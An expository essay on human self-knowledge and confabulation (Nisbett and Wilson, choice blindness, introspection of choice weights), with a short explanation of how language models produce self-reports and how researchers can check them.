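# Interpretive theories of human self-knowledge and what they imply for AI self-reports

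## Self-reports, privileged access and confabulation

A self-report is a statement that a person or a system makes about its own states, reasons or processes, such as "My knee hurts" or "I took the blue one because it was cheaper". Doctors use self-reports to measure pain, and survey researchers use them to measure opinion. Since the 1970s, psychologists have shown in experiments that people also give confident self-reports that are wrong, especially about why they acted as they did. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, explains such mistakes by arguing that people know their own beliefs and decisions through interpretation, much as they know other people's. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, now produce fluent self-reports too, and researchers have begun to ask what those reports are based on.

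Suppose a woman chooses one of two hotels. A friend asks why, and she says it was closer to the station. A chatbot that recommended the same hotel gives the same answer when its user asks why. Either answer is true only if the hotel is closer to the station and this made the difference to the choice. To be knowledge, the answer must also be more than a lucky guess. One way to meet this condition is grounding, the causal dependence of a report on the state it describes, so that changing the state would change the report. If the woman would have mentioned the station even when a photograph of the breakfast room had decided the matter, her answer has no grounding.

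She might still work out the answer, but then her friend could work it out too. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), give the example of a man who says that he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. They suspect that he asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, hit on a plausible answer, and at most quickly checked that his six worst enemies weren't there, all without examining his own enjoyment. His answer may well be true, but anyone who had the guest list and knew who his enemies were could have given it.

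### Four things that a self-report can be about

The hotel question asks for a cause. People can also report sensations, attitudes and processes, and they may be good at one kind of report and bad at another.

Reports of sensations, such as pains, itches and tastes, have the best claim to trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), medical researchers do not generally accept any behavioural or physiological measure of pain as overriding what the patient reports at the time. But Daniel Dennett and other critics argue that most people are badly mistaken about their own peripheral vision. In their view, people believe that they experience a broad, stable field of clear vision, when the clear region covers only one or two degrees of visual arc and moves about rapidly.

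A propositional attitude is a state directed at a content, such as the belief that fees should rise. Desires, judgements and decisions are also propositional attitudes. Having an attitude partly involves being disposed to act in certain ways. *Self-Knowledge* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of wanting lemonade, which is partly a readiness to walk to the refrigerator if one thinks there is some there. It is hard to see how looking inward could reveal such a disposition, and this makes knowledge of one's own attitudes harder to explain than knowledge of one's own pains.

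The cause of a response is whatever made the difference to it, such as the hotel's location, its price or its place at the top of the list. The process is the series of steps that led from the cause to the response. People easily mistake a step for the whole process. Nisbett and Wilson tell of an acquaintance who was sure he knew how he had just recalled his mother's maiden name, because he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which is the same. But this doesn't explain how he recalled his uncle's surname.

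People's reports of their mental steps can be accurate, though. In a 1978 study described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on introspection, Hamilton and Sanford asked people whether pairs of letters such as M and O were in alphabetical order, and then how they had reached the answer. Response times supported the reports. When people reported running through the letters in between, their response times increased with the number of letters they described running through, and when they reported simply knowing the answer, they had responded quickly however far apart the letters were.

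Evidence about one of these four objects does not automatically apply to the others. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that people have direct access to the processes behind their judgements, but they granted that people know their current sensations and know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans. Someone who is wrong about why she prefers a hotel can still be right that she prefers it. Carruthers thinks that mistakes about causes also cast doubt on self-knowledge of attitudes. On his view, a shopper who wrongly says she bought something because she judged it the softest on offer may never have made that judgement. He may be right, but this needs a further argument, because the original mistake was about a cause. Sackur (2026), in *Introspection*, leaves open the related question of whether the self-knowledge that social psychologists study forms a continuum with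 people's reports on elementary mental operations.

### Privileged access and authority

Privileged access is a way of learning about one's own mind that no one else can use. A self-report has authority when others cannot normally overrule it. Winokur (2021), in *Knowing and Expressing Ourselves*, describes authority as a special sort of deference that others owe a person, and tend to give her, when she ascribes current mental states to herself.

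Philosophers often pack more into "privileged access". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry on self-knowledge, uses the phrase for two claims together: that self-knowledge is especially secure, and that people sometimes acquire it by an exclusively first-personal method. It is better to reserve the phrase for the method, because a private method can be a poor one. The philosopher Crispin Wright offered the comparison of a kaleidoscope. Whoever holds it sees the pattern, and nobody else in the room does. But the holder may be colour-blind without knowing it, and friends who know the toy's design may know that the pattern has six-fold symmetry when she takes it to have eight-fold. (Wright meant the comparison to bring out how access to one's own mind differs from this. Philosophers who think of introspection as a kind of inner detection find it closer to the truth.)

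A person can have privileged access to their own attitudes without having authority about them, and the reverse, as two invented cases show. In the first, Ana and her sister each answer a hundred yes-or-no questions about Ana's attitudes. Ana consults an inner signal that nobody else can detect and gets 60 right, while her sister goes by Ana's behavior and gets 80 right. Ana has privileged access, but she lacks authority because a sensible listener will side with her sister when the two disagree. In the second case, Ben and a colleague answer the same kind of questions about Ben's attitudes. Both work from Ben's diary and conduct, and each gets 80 right. Ben has no privileged access, but he does have authority, because by custom nobody in their office contradicts a man about his own opinions, and so his answers are accepted, including the 20 wrong ones.

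On a view that philosophers sometimes attribute to Wittgenstein, the authority of self-reports comes mainly from social and linguistic practice. Someone who answers "I believe that it's raining" with "no, you don't" has ordinarily misunderstood how people use such sentences.

In an exchange with Carruthers, the philosopher Jordi Fernández took authority to mean that people are better at telling what they think than what others think. He argued that access could remain privileged even if people lacked authority in this sense. Carruthers replied that nobody would speak of authority if people were right about themselves 25 per cent of the time and about others 20 per cent, and he doubted that 80 per cent against 75 would count as authority either. He denies that people have a stronger kind of authority, which others cannot normally challenge. He regards it as an open empirical question whether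 people are somewhat more accurate about themselves than observers are.

The authority of a self-report also depends on what it describes. A patient's report of pain is normally accepted. But in the laboratory, when a report about a mental process conflicts with the best model built from behavioural and neural evidence, researchers trust the model, as Sackur notes, and treat the report as more data to explain.

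### Confabulation and mindreading

Confabulation is a sincere report about oneself that, unknown to the speaker, is ungrounded. Some of the clearest cases come from the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises in its entry on introspection. Surgeons had cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of his patients' brains, and the left half controlled speech. Gazzaniga showed the instruction to laugh to the right half only, and the patient laughed. Asked why, the patient said something like "You guys come up and test us every month", and joked about what a way that was to make a living. The left half had no information about the instruction, so the real cause could not have shaped the answer.

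The patient believed what he said, so he was not lying. He was not making an ordinary error either. A woman who says her headache began at noon, when it began at eleven, is mistaken, but her memory of the headache still guides what she says. In confabulation, that link is missing. A confabulated report can therefore be true by luck, as the party guest's may have been, so the falsity of a report is only indirect evidence of confabulation.

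The word "confabulation" has an older use in neurology, for a memory disorder. For example, patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, which often follows years of heavy drinking, may describe events that never happened and remain untroubled when corrected. That disorder usually involves brain damage and concerns memories of the past. In the sense used here, healthy people with good memories can also confabulate about their reasons for something they did seconds earlier.

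In psychology, mindreading means working out someone's mental states from their behaviour, speech and circumstances. For example, a listener who hears a colleague say that university fees should not rise will conclude that she believes it if she seems sincere and has no evident reason to mislead. People do this constantly and seldom notice. Carruthers's interpretive sensory-access (ISA) theory holds that people use the same faculty to learn about their own attitudes. A person has evidence that outsiders lack, such as her own inner speech, but she has to interpret it as she would interpret someone else's remark. If this is right, people will misread themselves whenever the evidence is misleading, and they will not notice.

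How well people can access their own mental states also matters to theories of consciousness. Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious when the subject represents herself as being in it, so a pain that its owner did not represent would be unconscious. On David Rosenthal's account, this representation is a thought. On most other theories, a mistaken self-report leaves the experience as it was. But if the representation makes the state conscious, a fault in how people represent their own states may be a fault in their consciousness as well as in their reports. Defenders of higher-order theories then have to explain what a person experiences when she represents herself as being in a state she is not in.

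### How a language model works

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is typically a short word or a fragment of a longer one. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. A three-hundred-word answer takes several hundred runs.

The model first turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer updates the list using its current numbers and the lists at earlier positions in the text. The list at one layer and one position is called an activation. After the last layer, the program turns the activation at the last position into probabilities for the next token. Users never see activations, but researchers who have the model's files can record and change them while the model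 runs.

The context is all the text that the model takes in on a given run: the developer's instructions, the user's messages and whatever the model has already written in the conversation. When a user asks "Why did you choose that one?", the hotel recommendation is in the context, and the model can generate a plausible reason for it, as it could for somebody else's recommendation. The explanation could also draw on traces of the computation behind the recommendation, because later positions have access to activations at earlier ones. However, the design doesn't guarantee that the explanation uses these traces.

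Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what each layer does. In pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and gradually adjust the weights so that it predicts the next token better. That text is full of people explaining their choices, so a model can learn what a good explanation sounds like without learning anything about itself. Fine-tuning turns this text predictor into an assistant by adjusting the weights further, using sample conversations and scores for the model's own answers. It also shapes self-reports directly, so a chatbot trained to deny having feelings will tend to deny them, whatever is happening in its activations.

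Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer. They generate this text token by token, like any other output, and it can influence the answer because it enters the context. Although the text reads like a record of the process, it may omit a factor that determined the answer.

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have attitudes, let alone sensations. Either way, a model's responses have causes and its computations have steps, and researchers can study both more easily than they can in humans. If a model recommends a hotel, for example, they can change one word of the context, run the model again and see whether it still recommends that hotel. The model's report about why it chose the hotel can therefore be right or wrong, and researchers can check it without first deciding whether the model has a mind.

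Two questions remain. How privileged is human self-access for sensations, attitudes, causes and processes, each considered separately? And when a language model explains its choice, does it produce the explanation the same way a person does?

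## Nisbett and Wilson's evidence on reports of causes

Much of the evidence against privileged access concerns people's reports of causes, and much of that evidence comes from Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 paper. They began by observing that almost anyone can explain why they took their job or got married, but hardly anyone can explain how they judged the distance of a parked car. Several psychologists had already claimed that people are aware of the results of their thinking but never of the process. These psychologists had cited no data on judgement or choice, however, and their claim left unexplained where people's fluent answers about their choices come from.

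Nisbett and Wilson drew three conclusions. First, people often can't report accurately how a particular stimulus affected a judgement or choice, and sometimes they are unaware of the stimulus, of their own response, or of having made any inference at all. Second, when people do report such effects, they may rely on general beliefs about which kinds of things cause which responses, rather than on a memory of what went on in their heads. Third, correct reports come about in the same way, when one of these beliefs happens to fit the case. The third conclusion is the boldest, because it means that even a long run of true explanations wouldn't show that people have privileged access to the causes of their responses.

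### Causes that people overlooked

One of the experiments they drew on was conducted by Norman Maier in 1931. He hung two cords from the ceiling of a room full of poles, clamps and extension cords, and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart to reach one while holding the other. People easily found three solutions, such as lengthening a cord with an extension cord, and each time Maier told them to do it a different way. Most then got stuck. After several minutes, Maier casually set one of the cords swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, the person tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum and caught it while holding the other one. Maier immediately asked how the idea had come. One person answered, "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor said that he had thought of swinging across a river and had pictured monkeys in trees.

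When Maier pressed them, slightly less than a third of the participants mentioned his hint. Maier had also established that twirling a weight on a cord helped nobody, and he did this in front of some participants before giving the useful hint. All of them credited the twirling and denied that the moving cord had played any part. They seem to have picked the twirling because a weight on a cord resembles the solution more closely than a bare cord does. The participants who answered correctly may also have picked the hint that looked most likely, with only one to pick from. The decoy doesn't prove this, since some of those who answered correctly may really have remembered seeing the cord move and getting the idea.

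Nisbett had met the same problem in his own work. In 1966 he and Schachter gave people electric shocks of increasing strength. Some participants first took a dummy pill and heard that it would cause palpitations, trembling hands and butterflies in the stomach, which are also the symptoms of a shock. They accepted four times as much current as the others, presumably because they blamed the pill for how they felt. Yet only 3 of 12 said that they had made this connection. In a typical answer, one participant said that he had built radios as a boy and had perhaps got used to shocks. When the experimenter explained the hypothesis, people usually said that it was interesting and that many others probably reacted that way, but that they had not. Even if the hypothesis was wrong, something about the pill and its description made the difference, and most participants gave it no role. Interviews after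 experiments on cognitive dissonance, in which people adjust an attitude to fit what they have just done, went much the same way.

People can also fail to notice that their opinion has changed. In 1973, Goethals and Reckman recorded high-school students' views on busing, which meant transporting pupils between districts to integrate schools. A week or two later, the students discussed the subject in small groups of like-minded people, along with a confederate of the researchers who argued persistently for the other side. Most of the students who had favoured busing ended up opposing it. The researchers then asked the students to recall their original opinions and warned them that they would check the answers. Those who had originally favoured busing remembered, on average, having opposed it all along. None of the participants said that the discussion had changed their position. They could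 report their present opinion, but if they didn't know that it had changed, they could hardly report the cause.

Many of these experiments relied on deception or unusual situations, so Nisbett and Wilson ran a series of small studies of more ordinary judgements. They made sure that participants knew about the stimulus and their own response, and mostly chose topics where participants had little pride at stake.

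In one study, 81 male psychology students memorised pairs of words, some of which were cues for a later task. For example, learning "ocean–moon" was expected to make students more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight cues made the target answer more frequent, raising it on average from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could recall nearly all the pairs, but almost never gave them as a reason for an answer. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, their mother used it, or they liked the box. When the researchers asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably had an effect.

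To find out whether this third knew something, Nisbett and Wilson calculated an "awareness ratio" for each target word. They divided the number of students who reported an influence by the number whom the cue had influenced. The second number can't be observed, so they estimated it by subtracting the number of students who gave the target word without the cue from the number who gave it after learning the cue.

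Suppose 40 students learn "ocean–moon" and 40 do not, and eight of the first group and four of the second say "Tide". About four of the eight would have said it anyway, so the cue influenced about four. If three students report an influence, the awareness ratio is 3 divided by 4, or 75 per cent. For another word, suppose 20 students give the target answer with the cue and 15 without it. The cue then influenced about five students, and if 12 report an influence, the ratio is 12 divided by 5, or 240 per cent.

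The real ratios ran from 0 to 244 per cent. A ratio of 0 means that the cue worked and nobody noticed. In the invented case of 240 per cent, at least seven of the 12 students credited a cue that had made no difference to their answer. If students could detect the influence of a cue, the ratios should be near 100 per cent for every word. (Even 100 per cent wouldn't prove awareness, because the four students who report an influence may not be the four whom the cue influenced.)

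The measure is crude, though, so the wide range of the ratios is weaker evidence than it looks. It divides by a small difference between two counts, so a difference of two students can change it a lot. If chance had moved two students in the first example, the estimate of four could have been two or six, and the ratio 150 or 50 per cent. The measure also works only if the cue had no effect on students who would have said "Tide" anyway, but the cue may have brought the word to mind sooner.

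### What the shoppers got wrong

In the paper's best-known study, Nisbett and Wilson had tried to influence shoppers through the smell of clothes, but found an effect of position instead. Posing as consumer researchers in shops, they asked 378 passers-by to pick the best-quality nightgown from four different ones, and another 52 to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. In both studies people favoured items further to the right, and they chose the rightmost stockings almost four times as often as the leftmost. No one mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, virtually all said no, usually with a worried glance that suggested they found the question strange.

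It isn't obvious what the shoppers got wrong. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people may hold off on the first items they see out of a habit of shopping around. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that a shopper in a case like this doesn't base her decision on position. Suppose she inspects the stockings from left to right and switches to each new pair as long as it seems no worse than the last. She will end up with the rightmost pair, but she compared quality at each step. If she says she chose it for its quality, she has described her comparisons fairly well.

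Even on this defence, she is wrong if she says that the last pair had a finer knit than the others, because the pairs were identical. Her answer also leaves out the order in which she looked at them, which led her to choose the last pair rather than the first. She has reported a real step in her decision but mistaken it for the cause.

*Telling Just What We Know* (*Philosophy*, 2025) objects to a different part of the argument. It argues that researchers who cite the stocking study against introspection ask about the psychological causes of a decision, whereas introspection is directed at the process of deciding. It also argues that they confuse introspection with reasoning or with looking back. The shopper may well have been aware of comparing, hesitating and settling on a pair, but nobody asked her about that. The study therefore doesn't show that people lack access to their decisions as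 they make them. It does still count against people's explanations of why they chose what they did, which are what Nisbett and Wilson chiefly set out to test.

In another study, students watched an interview with a college teacher who spoke with a European accent. Half of them saw him being pleasant and enthusiastic, and half saw him being rigid and distrustful of his students. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the warm version found these traits attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Psychologists call this a halo effect. The students denied that their liking for the teacher had affected these ratings. Those who had seen the cold version said instead that his accent, looks and mannerisms had made them like him less.

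### Causes that people imagined

In three further studies, participants reported influences that the researchers couldn't detect. In the clearest of these, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* about a drunken mother who accidentally drowns her baby. The researchers removed a passage about the baby's messy crib from some copies, a physical description of the baby from others, and both from a third set. Neither passage changed the emotional impact readers reported. Average ratings with and without each passage differed by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. But 86 per cent of the students who had read the crib passage said it had increased the impact.

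The students may have understood the question differently. Someone who says that a passage added to the impact may mean that she found it upsetting, but not have considered how upset she would have been without it. A weaker reply is that an average can hide opposite effects on different readers. This is possible, but it can't show that all of the 86 per cent were right, because the passage would then have had to reduce the impact sharply for most of the remaining 14 per cent to keep the average unchanged.

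In the second study, 90 students saw a documentary, some with a power saw running in the hall and some with the projector out of focus. Neither distraction lowered their ratings of the film. Of those who heard the saw, 55 per cent said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. Most of those who watched the blurred film correctly said the focus had made no difference, though 27 per cent said it had lowered at least one rating. In the third study, 75 students predicted how much electric shock they would take in an experiment. An assurance of "no permanent damage" had no effect on their predictions, but most of those who read it thought it had.

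Another study in the series found both kinds of mistake. Sixty students estimated the average behaviour of their fellow students in three experiments, and some of them first learned how one randomly chosen participant had behaved. This example strongly influenced the estimates for some experiments and had no effect on others. The students reported relying on it moderately in every case, as we would expect if their reports were ungrounded.

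Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected participants to be wrong. This is a serious bias, so their studies can't be used to estimate how often people are wrong in daily life. But they add that most of the stimuli they expected to influence participants had no effect, many they expected to have no effect did have one, and their predictions were generally no more accurate than the participants' reports. They also concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that participants who named another cause may have been right that it mattered more.

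### Beliefs about what causes what

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people make these errors because they judge plausibility. When asked whether a stimulus affected them, people consider whether that sort of stimulus would produce that sort of response. It seems plausible that a filthy crib would make a sad scene sadder, but not that stockings would be more attractive because of their place on a table. Nisbett and Wilson compare this to work by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who had found that people judge whether a man is a librarian by how well he fits their idea of one and ignore how few librarians there are.

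Some of these beliefs about causes come from culture, which supplies explicit rules, such as stopping when the light changes, and unspoken assumptions, such as that flowers please the person who receives them. Others come from experience, as when a golfer notices that he is grouchy after a bad round. When a case is entirely new, people can rely on how closely the stimulus resembles the response. Most such beliefs may be sound, but they produce false reports when people apply them to cases they don't fit.

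The theory also predicts when reports will be right. If a stranger walks up to a man, hits him and walks away, the man will know why he dislikes the stranger, because the cause is salient and plausible and has no serious rivals. Reports should be poor when the cause is the order of the options, or something that didn't happen, such as a friendly gesture that never came. They should also be poor when a small cause has a large effect. Insomniacs whom Storms and Nisbett interviewed in 1970 blamed stress or chronic anxiety for their sleeplessness, and overlooked things like an overheated room or smoking just before bed.

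Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers can say, with some accuracy, how much weight they give to different test scores or financial indicators, which seemed to contradict the theory. Nisbett and Wilson answer that these people learned the rules in training. They could probably have stated the same weights before seeing any cases, so their accuracy is not evidence that they observed themselves using those weights.

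That answer shows why Smith and Miller (1978) called the position unfalsifiable. Nisbett and Wilson can take a wrong report as evidence that people lack access to the cause, and explain a correct one by saying that people's beliefs about causes happened to fit. If researchers decide which causes are plausible from which reports were correct, no result could count against the theory. They need a measure of plausibility that doesn't depend on the reports, and one way to get it is to ask people who weren't in the experiment.

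### The observer comparison

The observer comparison tests whether an outsider with the same public information would give the same report as the person herself, or an equally accurate one. Nisbett and Wilson applied it to several of their studies. When they described the word-pair study to outsiders, the outsiders' guesses about which cues would work correlated with the students' reports, and both correlated slightly negatively with the real effects. Students who had read the Updike extract without the two passages predicted almost exactly the effects that the other students wrongly reported.

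The most thorough comparison comes from an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five things: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether she had superb academic credentials, whether she spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated how intelligent, sympathetic, flexible and likeable she seemed, and then said how each factor had influenced each rating. Outsiders, who never saw the file, answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect their liking for her.

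In the table below, a correlation of 1 means the two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Rating | Readers' reports and outsiders' predictions | Readers' reports and real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |

The readers' reports were very accurate for intelligence, where everyone knows what is supposed to count, but worthless for the other three ratings. Outsiders' predictions were about as accurate as the readers' reports for each rating. For intelligence, the outsiders' predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the real effects, slightly higher than the readers' reports.

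For this reason, Nisbett and Wilson proposed a new test of awareness. Psychologists had counted a correct report as a sign of awareness, but Nisbett and Wilson wanted to require that the report also be more accurate than one from an observer who has only a general description of the situation. This rules out true reports that anyone could have given, like the party guest's, as evidence of awareness. But when the person and the observer are equally accurate, that is weaker evidence against awareness than they suggest. The man whom the stranger hit may remember the blow and the anger that followed, while an observer works out the same answer from general knowledge.

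A report that is more accurate than an observer's isn't conclusive evidence of introspection either, because the person may have used private information that isn't about the mental process. For example, a man may know from experience that he loathes being slapped on the back by strangers, and use this to explain his bad mood after a party. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people will sometimes be more accurate than observers for this reason.

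### Groups and individuals

The correlations in the table also can't show whether any one reader was right about herself, because each compares averages across readers for the five factors. Suppose the spilled coffee made half of the readers like the applicant more and the other half like her less by the same amount, and every reader reported this correctly. The average effect and the average report would both be zero. An outsider who said that spilling coffee makes no difference would seem as accurate as the readers.

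Smith and Miller obtained the data and compared each reader's reports with her own ratings. According to *In Search of Introspection* (MacCoun, 1983), readers who called a factor influential tended to have given ratings above the average for that factor. The correlations were small but statistically significant, and Smith and Miller took them as clear evidence of access. The correlations show that the reports contained some information about individuals that the averages had hidden. But a reader might have noticed that she had given a high rating and inferred, without any access to the process, that the applicant's good points must have swayed her.

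Smith and Miller and several other critics also attacked the design because each participant had seen only one version of the file or the teacher. A student who saw the cold teacher had no warm one to compare him with, and even the researchers could only find the effect by comparing the two groups. In *Self-reports on mental processes*, Nihm describes the inference that critics find suspect, in which researchers conclude that people don't understand the causes of their own behaviour because they fail to identify the variable that the experimenter manipulated.

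Nisbett and Lee Ross replied in 1980 that people usually encounter only one version of a situation, since nobody gets to know the same teacher in both a warm and a cold version. "Life itself has a between design", they wrote. They also pointed out that a person who sees every version can work out the cause from how her own ratings change. This is a fair defence of the studies as a test of everyday explanations, but it leaves open whether people could report the influences on them under better conditions.

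MacCoun reviews several studies in which each participant judged many cases, with mixed results. In 1980, Peter White had people rate their liking for 32 fictitious persons and report how each piece of information had affected them, either immediately or a week later. The immediate reports were significantly more accurate for three of the five traits. When White averaged across people, as Nisbett and Bellows had done, the effects disappeared. A year later, Wright and Rip asked 140 high-school students and their parents to rank 32 imaginary colleges, then report their own preferences and guess those of the rest of the family. People reported their own preferences significantly more accurately than their relatives guessed them, although the relatives had known them for years.

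Weiss and Brown got the opposite result with mood. Women recorded their mood every day for two months, along with the weather, the day of the week and other possible influences. At the end, their beliefs about how much each influence had affected their mood were far from the weights the researchers calculated from the records, and outsiders' answers were almost identical to the women's. The results may differ because people can rank colleges by deliberately comparing things they have been told about, but they don't arrive at a mood by deliberately weighing influences such as the day of the week.

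### Reporting during the task

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, offer an explanation of why some reports are better than others. They start from the idea that people can report what they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory. If someone thinks aloud while solving a problem, she puts this information into words. If the experimenter asks her afterwards, she has to retrieve it from memory, and some of it will be gone. If he asks about something she never attended to, she has nothing to retrieve and can only infer an answer. They trace the inaccurate reports in the earlier research to this last kind of question.

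The form of the question matters too. If an experimenter asks someone whether she broke a problem into smaller goals, she could say yes without remembering anything, because that sounds like a sensible way to solve a problem. If she names a particular goal, and it fits other evidence of how she approached the problem, her answer is much harder to explain without supposing that she remembered the goal.

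Ericsson and Simon therefore agree with Nisbett and Wilson that people often infer their answers, but disagree about how far this extends. The shoppers couldn't remember being influenced by position if they had never paid attention to it, but this isn't evidence about information they did attend to. Nisbett and Wilson had similarly conceded that they couldn't claim accurate reports were impossible, because they hadn't interrupted anyone in the middle of a decision or trained anyone to observe it.

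Thinking aloud is unlikely to solve the problem of causes, however. A shopper who talked as she compared the pairs might have mentioned the knit and colour of each, and still have missed that she was favouring whichever one she saw last. In a master's thesis, MacCoun tested whether paying attention helps. He asked people to evaluate 32 persons from descriptions of their traits. A third of the participants thought out loud, a third were told to attend carefully to the task, and a third had no special instructions. Their reports of what had influenced them were significantly accurate overall, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions. One study can't settle the matter, but this one doesn't suggest that attention alone makes the reports more accurate.

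### The weights behind a choice

Better methods have since produced much stronger evidence that people know something about their own choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, studied choices between options with several attributes, such as homes that differ in size, kitchen quality and traffic noise. The weight of an attribute is how much it counts in the choice. A renter might give size a weight of 0.75 and kitchen quality 0.20. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen, so its value is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1, or about 0.70. Home B scores 0.5 for size and 1.0 for its kitchen, so its value is about 0.58, and so she chooses Home A.

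Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone chooses by adding up weighted scores like this. In the new studies, only about 40 per cent of people did. The others used shortcuts, such as relying on a single attribute or giving equal weight to every attribute they cared about. Someone who truthfully reported a shortcut would have looked inaccurate under the old assumption.

Each participant made 100 choices between two options with nine attributes each. They were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report on it. Afterwards they reported how much weight they had given each attribute and which shortcuts they had used. The researchers worked out the true weights and methods by fitting mathematical models to the choices. In two studies of homes, the correlation between each person's reported and fitted weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86. In a study of films,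 where participants had to watch the trailer of one of the films they had chosen, it averaged 0.57.

Some of this accuracy was easy to achieve. About half of the people choosing homes had used a single attribute, so they only had to name it. The averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52 without them and the smaller group who used a single attribute to choose films. People were less accurate in reporting their overall method. Between 35 and 47 per cent got it fully right, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the average correlation for weights in the studies of homes. Their mean prediction was 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80.

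For the observer comparison, Morris and colleagues showed new participants all the choices that one of the original participants had made, and paid them according to how accurately they identified that person's weights and methods. These observers had far more information than Nisbett and Bellows's outsiders, who saw only a summary, but they were still less accurate than the choosers. The choosers' average correlation was higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the observers averaged about 0.63 and 0.32. By Nisbett and Wilson's test, the choosers were therefore aware of their weights.

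This is hard to reconcile with the view that people explain their choices only through beliefs that everyone shares. It doesn't prove that choosers observed the process, because a chooser might know from earlier experience that she hates small homes. Morris and colleagues think earlier experience is unlikely to be the full explanation. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate about themselves, and observers demographically similar to the chooser did no better than other observers.

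The results also don't contradict the finding about the stockings. The nine attributes were labeled in a table on the screen, and all of them were respectable reasons for choosing a home or a film. Nobody asked the participants whether an option's position on the screen had swayed them. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less aware of an attribute's influence when the attribute isn't explicitly identified for them, and that repeated, low-stakes choices may encourage simple strategies that are easy to report.

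A student thesis by Farber (2026) suggests that people know much less about what drives their choices of food. In the study, 471 people each made 27 choices between foods that differed in nine attributes, and then ranked the attributes by importance. The attribute they ranked first matched the one their choices implied for only 12.9 per cent of them, barely better than the 11 per cent or so expected by chance. But 27 choices are few for estimating how much weight a person gives to each of nine attributes. Morris and colleagues used 100 because their simulations showed that measuring one person's weights accurately took a large number of trials. Some of Farber's mismatches may therefore come from errors in estimating what people cared about, and not from errors in their knowledge of it.

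Morris and colleagues suggest an experiment that would separate introspection from background knowledge. Subtle visual cues can change how much weight people give to different attributes, in ways they would find hard to predict. If people could still report how a cue had changed their choices, neither general beliefs nor memories of past choices would easily explain their accuracy. The experiment would also test grounding directly. Researchers have already tried a version of it on language models, using further training to change how the models weigh attributes when making a choice.

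## Mistaken reports of one's own choices

Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were wrong about why they chose a pair of stockings, but they knew which pair they had chosen. In later experiments, people were wrong about the choice itself. They said they preferred an option they had turned down seconds earlier, and explained why. This goes further than an error about causes because it concerns people's own evaluations, which even Nisbett and Wilson thought people knew well.

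The newer experiments can also show that a particular person's report is wrong. The experimenter sees which picture someone points to, so if she then explains why she picked the other, he knows she is mistaken. The stocking study could show only that position influenced shoppers as a group, not that it influenced any particular shopper.

### The card swap

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to get people to explain choices they had not made. An experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one she found more attractive. He laid the photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table, and she picked it up and explained her choice. On some trials, he had hidden behind each photograph a second card showing the other face. He slid the hidden card across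 and covered the original with his sleeve, so she picked up the face she had rejected. The switch took about two seconds.

Each of the 120 participants judged 15 pairs of faces, three of which the experimenter swapped. Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and some had as long as they liked. The researchers excluded two people who saw at once how the trick worked, which left 354 swapped trials. Participants noticed the swap at the time in 46 of these (13 per cent). Even with unlimited time and faces that looked little alike, the figure was no higher than 27 per cent.

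The researchers then asked participants whether anything about the experiment had seemed odd, and later explained the trick and asked again. Anyone who now claimed to have noticed could sort through the pictures and pick out the swapped ones. The researchers counted the swaps these participants picked out as detections, even if they also picked out some pictures they had really chosen. On this generous count, participants detected at most 26 per cent of the swaps.

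Before explaining the trick, the researchers asked people who had shown no suspicion to imagine an experiment in which someone secretly switched the faces, and whether they would notice. Of those who had missed every swap, 84 per cent believed they would. Johansson and colleagues call the failure to notice a swap "choice blindness".

Some explanations fit only the face the participant was holding. For example, someone who had pointed to a blonde woman might say that he chose her for her dark hair. This is confabulation, since dark hair can't have been the reason for his choice. Other explanations fit only the original choice. One participant, holding a picture of a solemn woman, said that he had chosen her because she smiled. The rest were too general to assign to either face.

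### Explanations of real and swapped choices

In the 2005 experiment, raters who didn't know which trials involved a swap found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between participants' explanations of swapped and unswapped choices. Participants questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but only in 5 per cent of those explanations. If people explained a choice by remembering how they made it, their explanations of choices they never made should have been vaguer, shorter or less confident.

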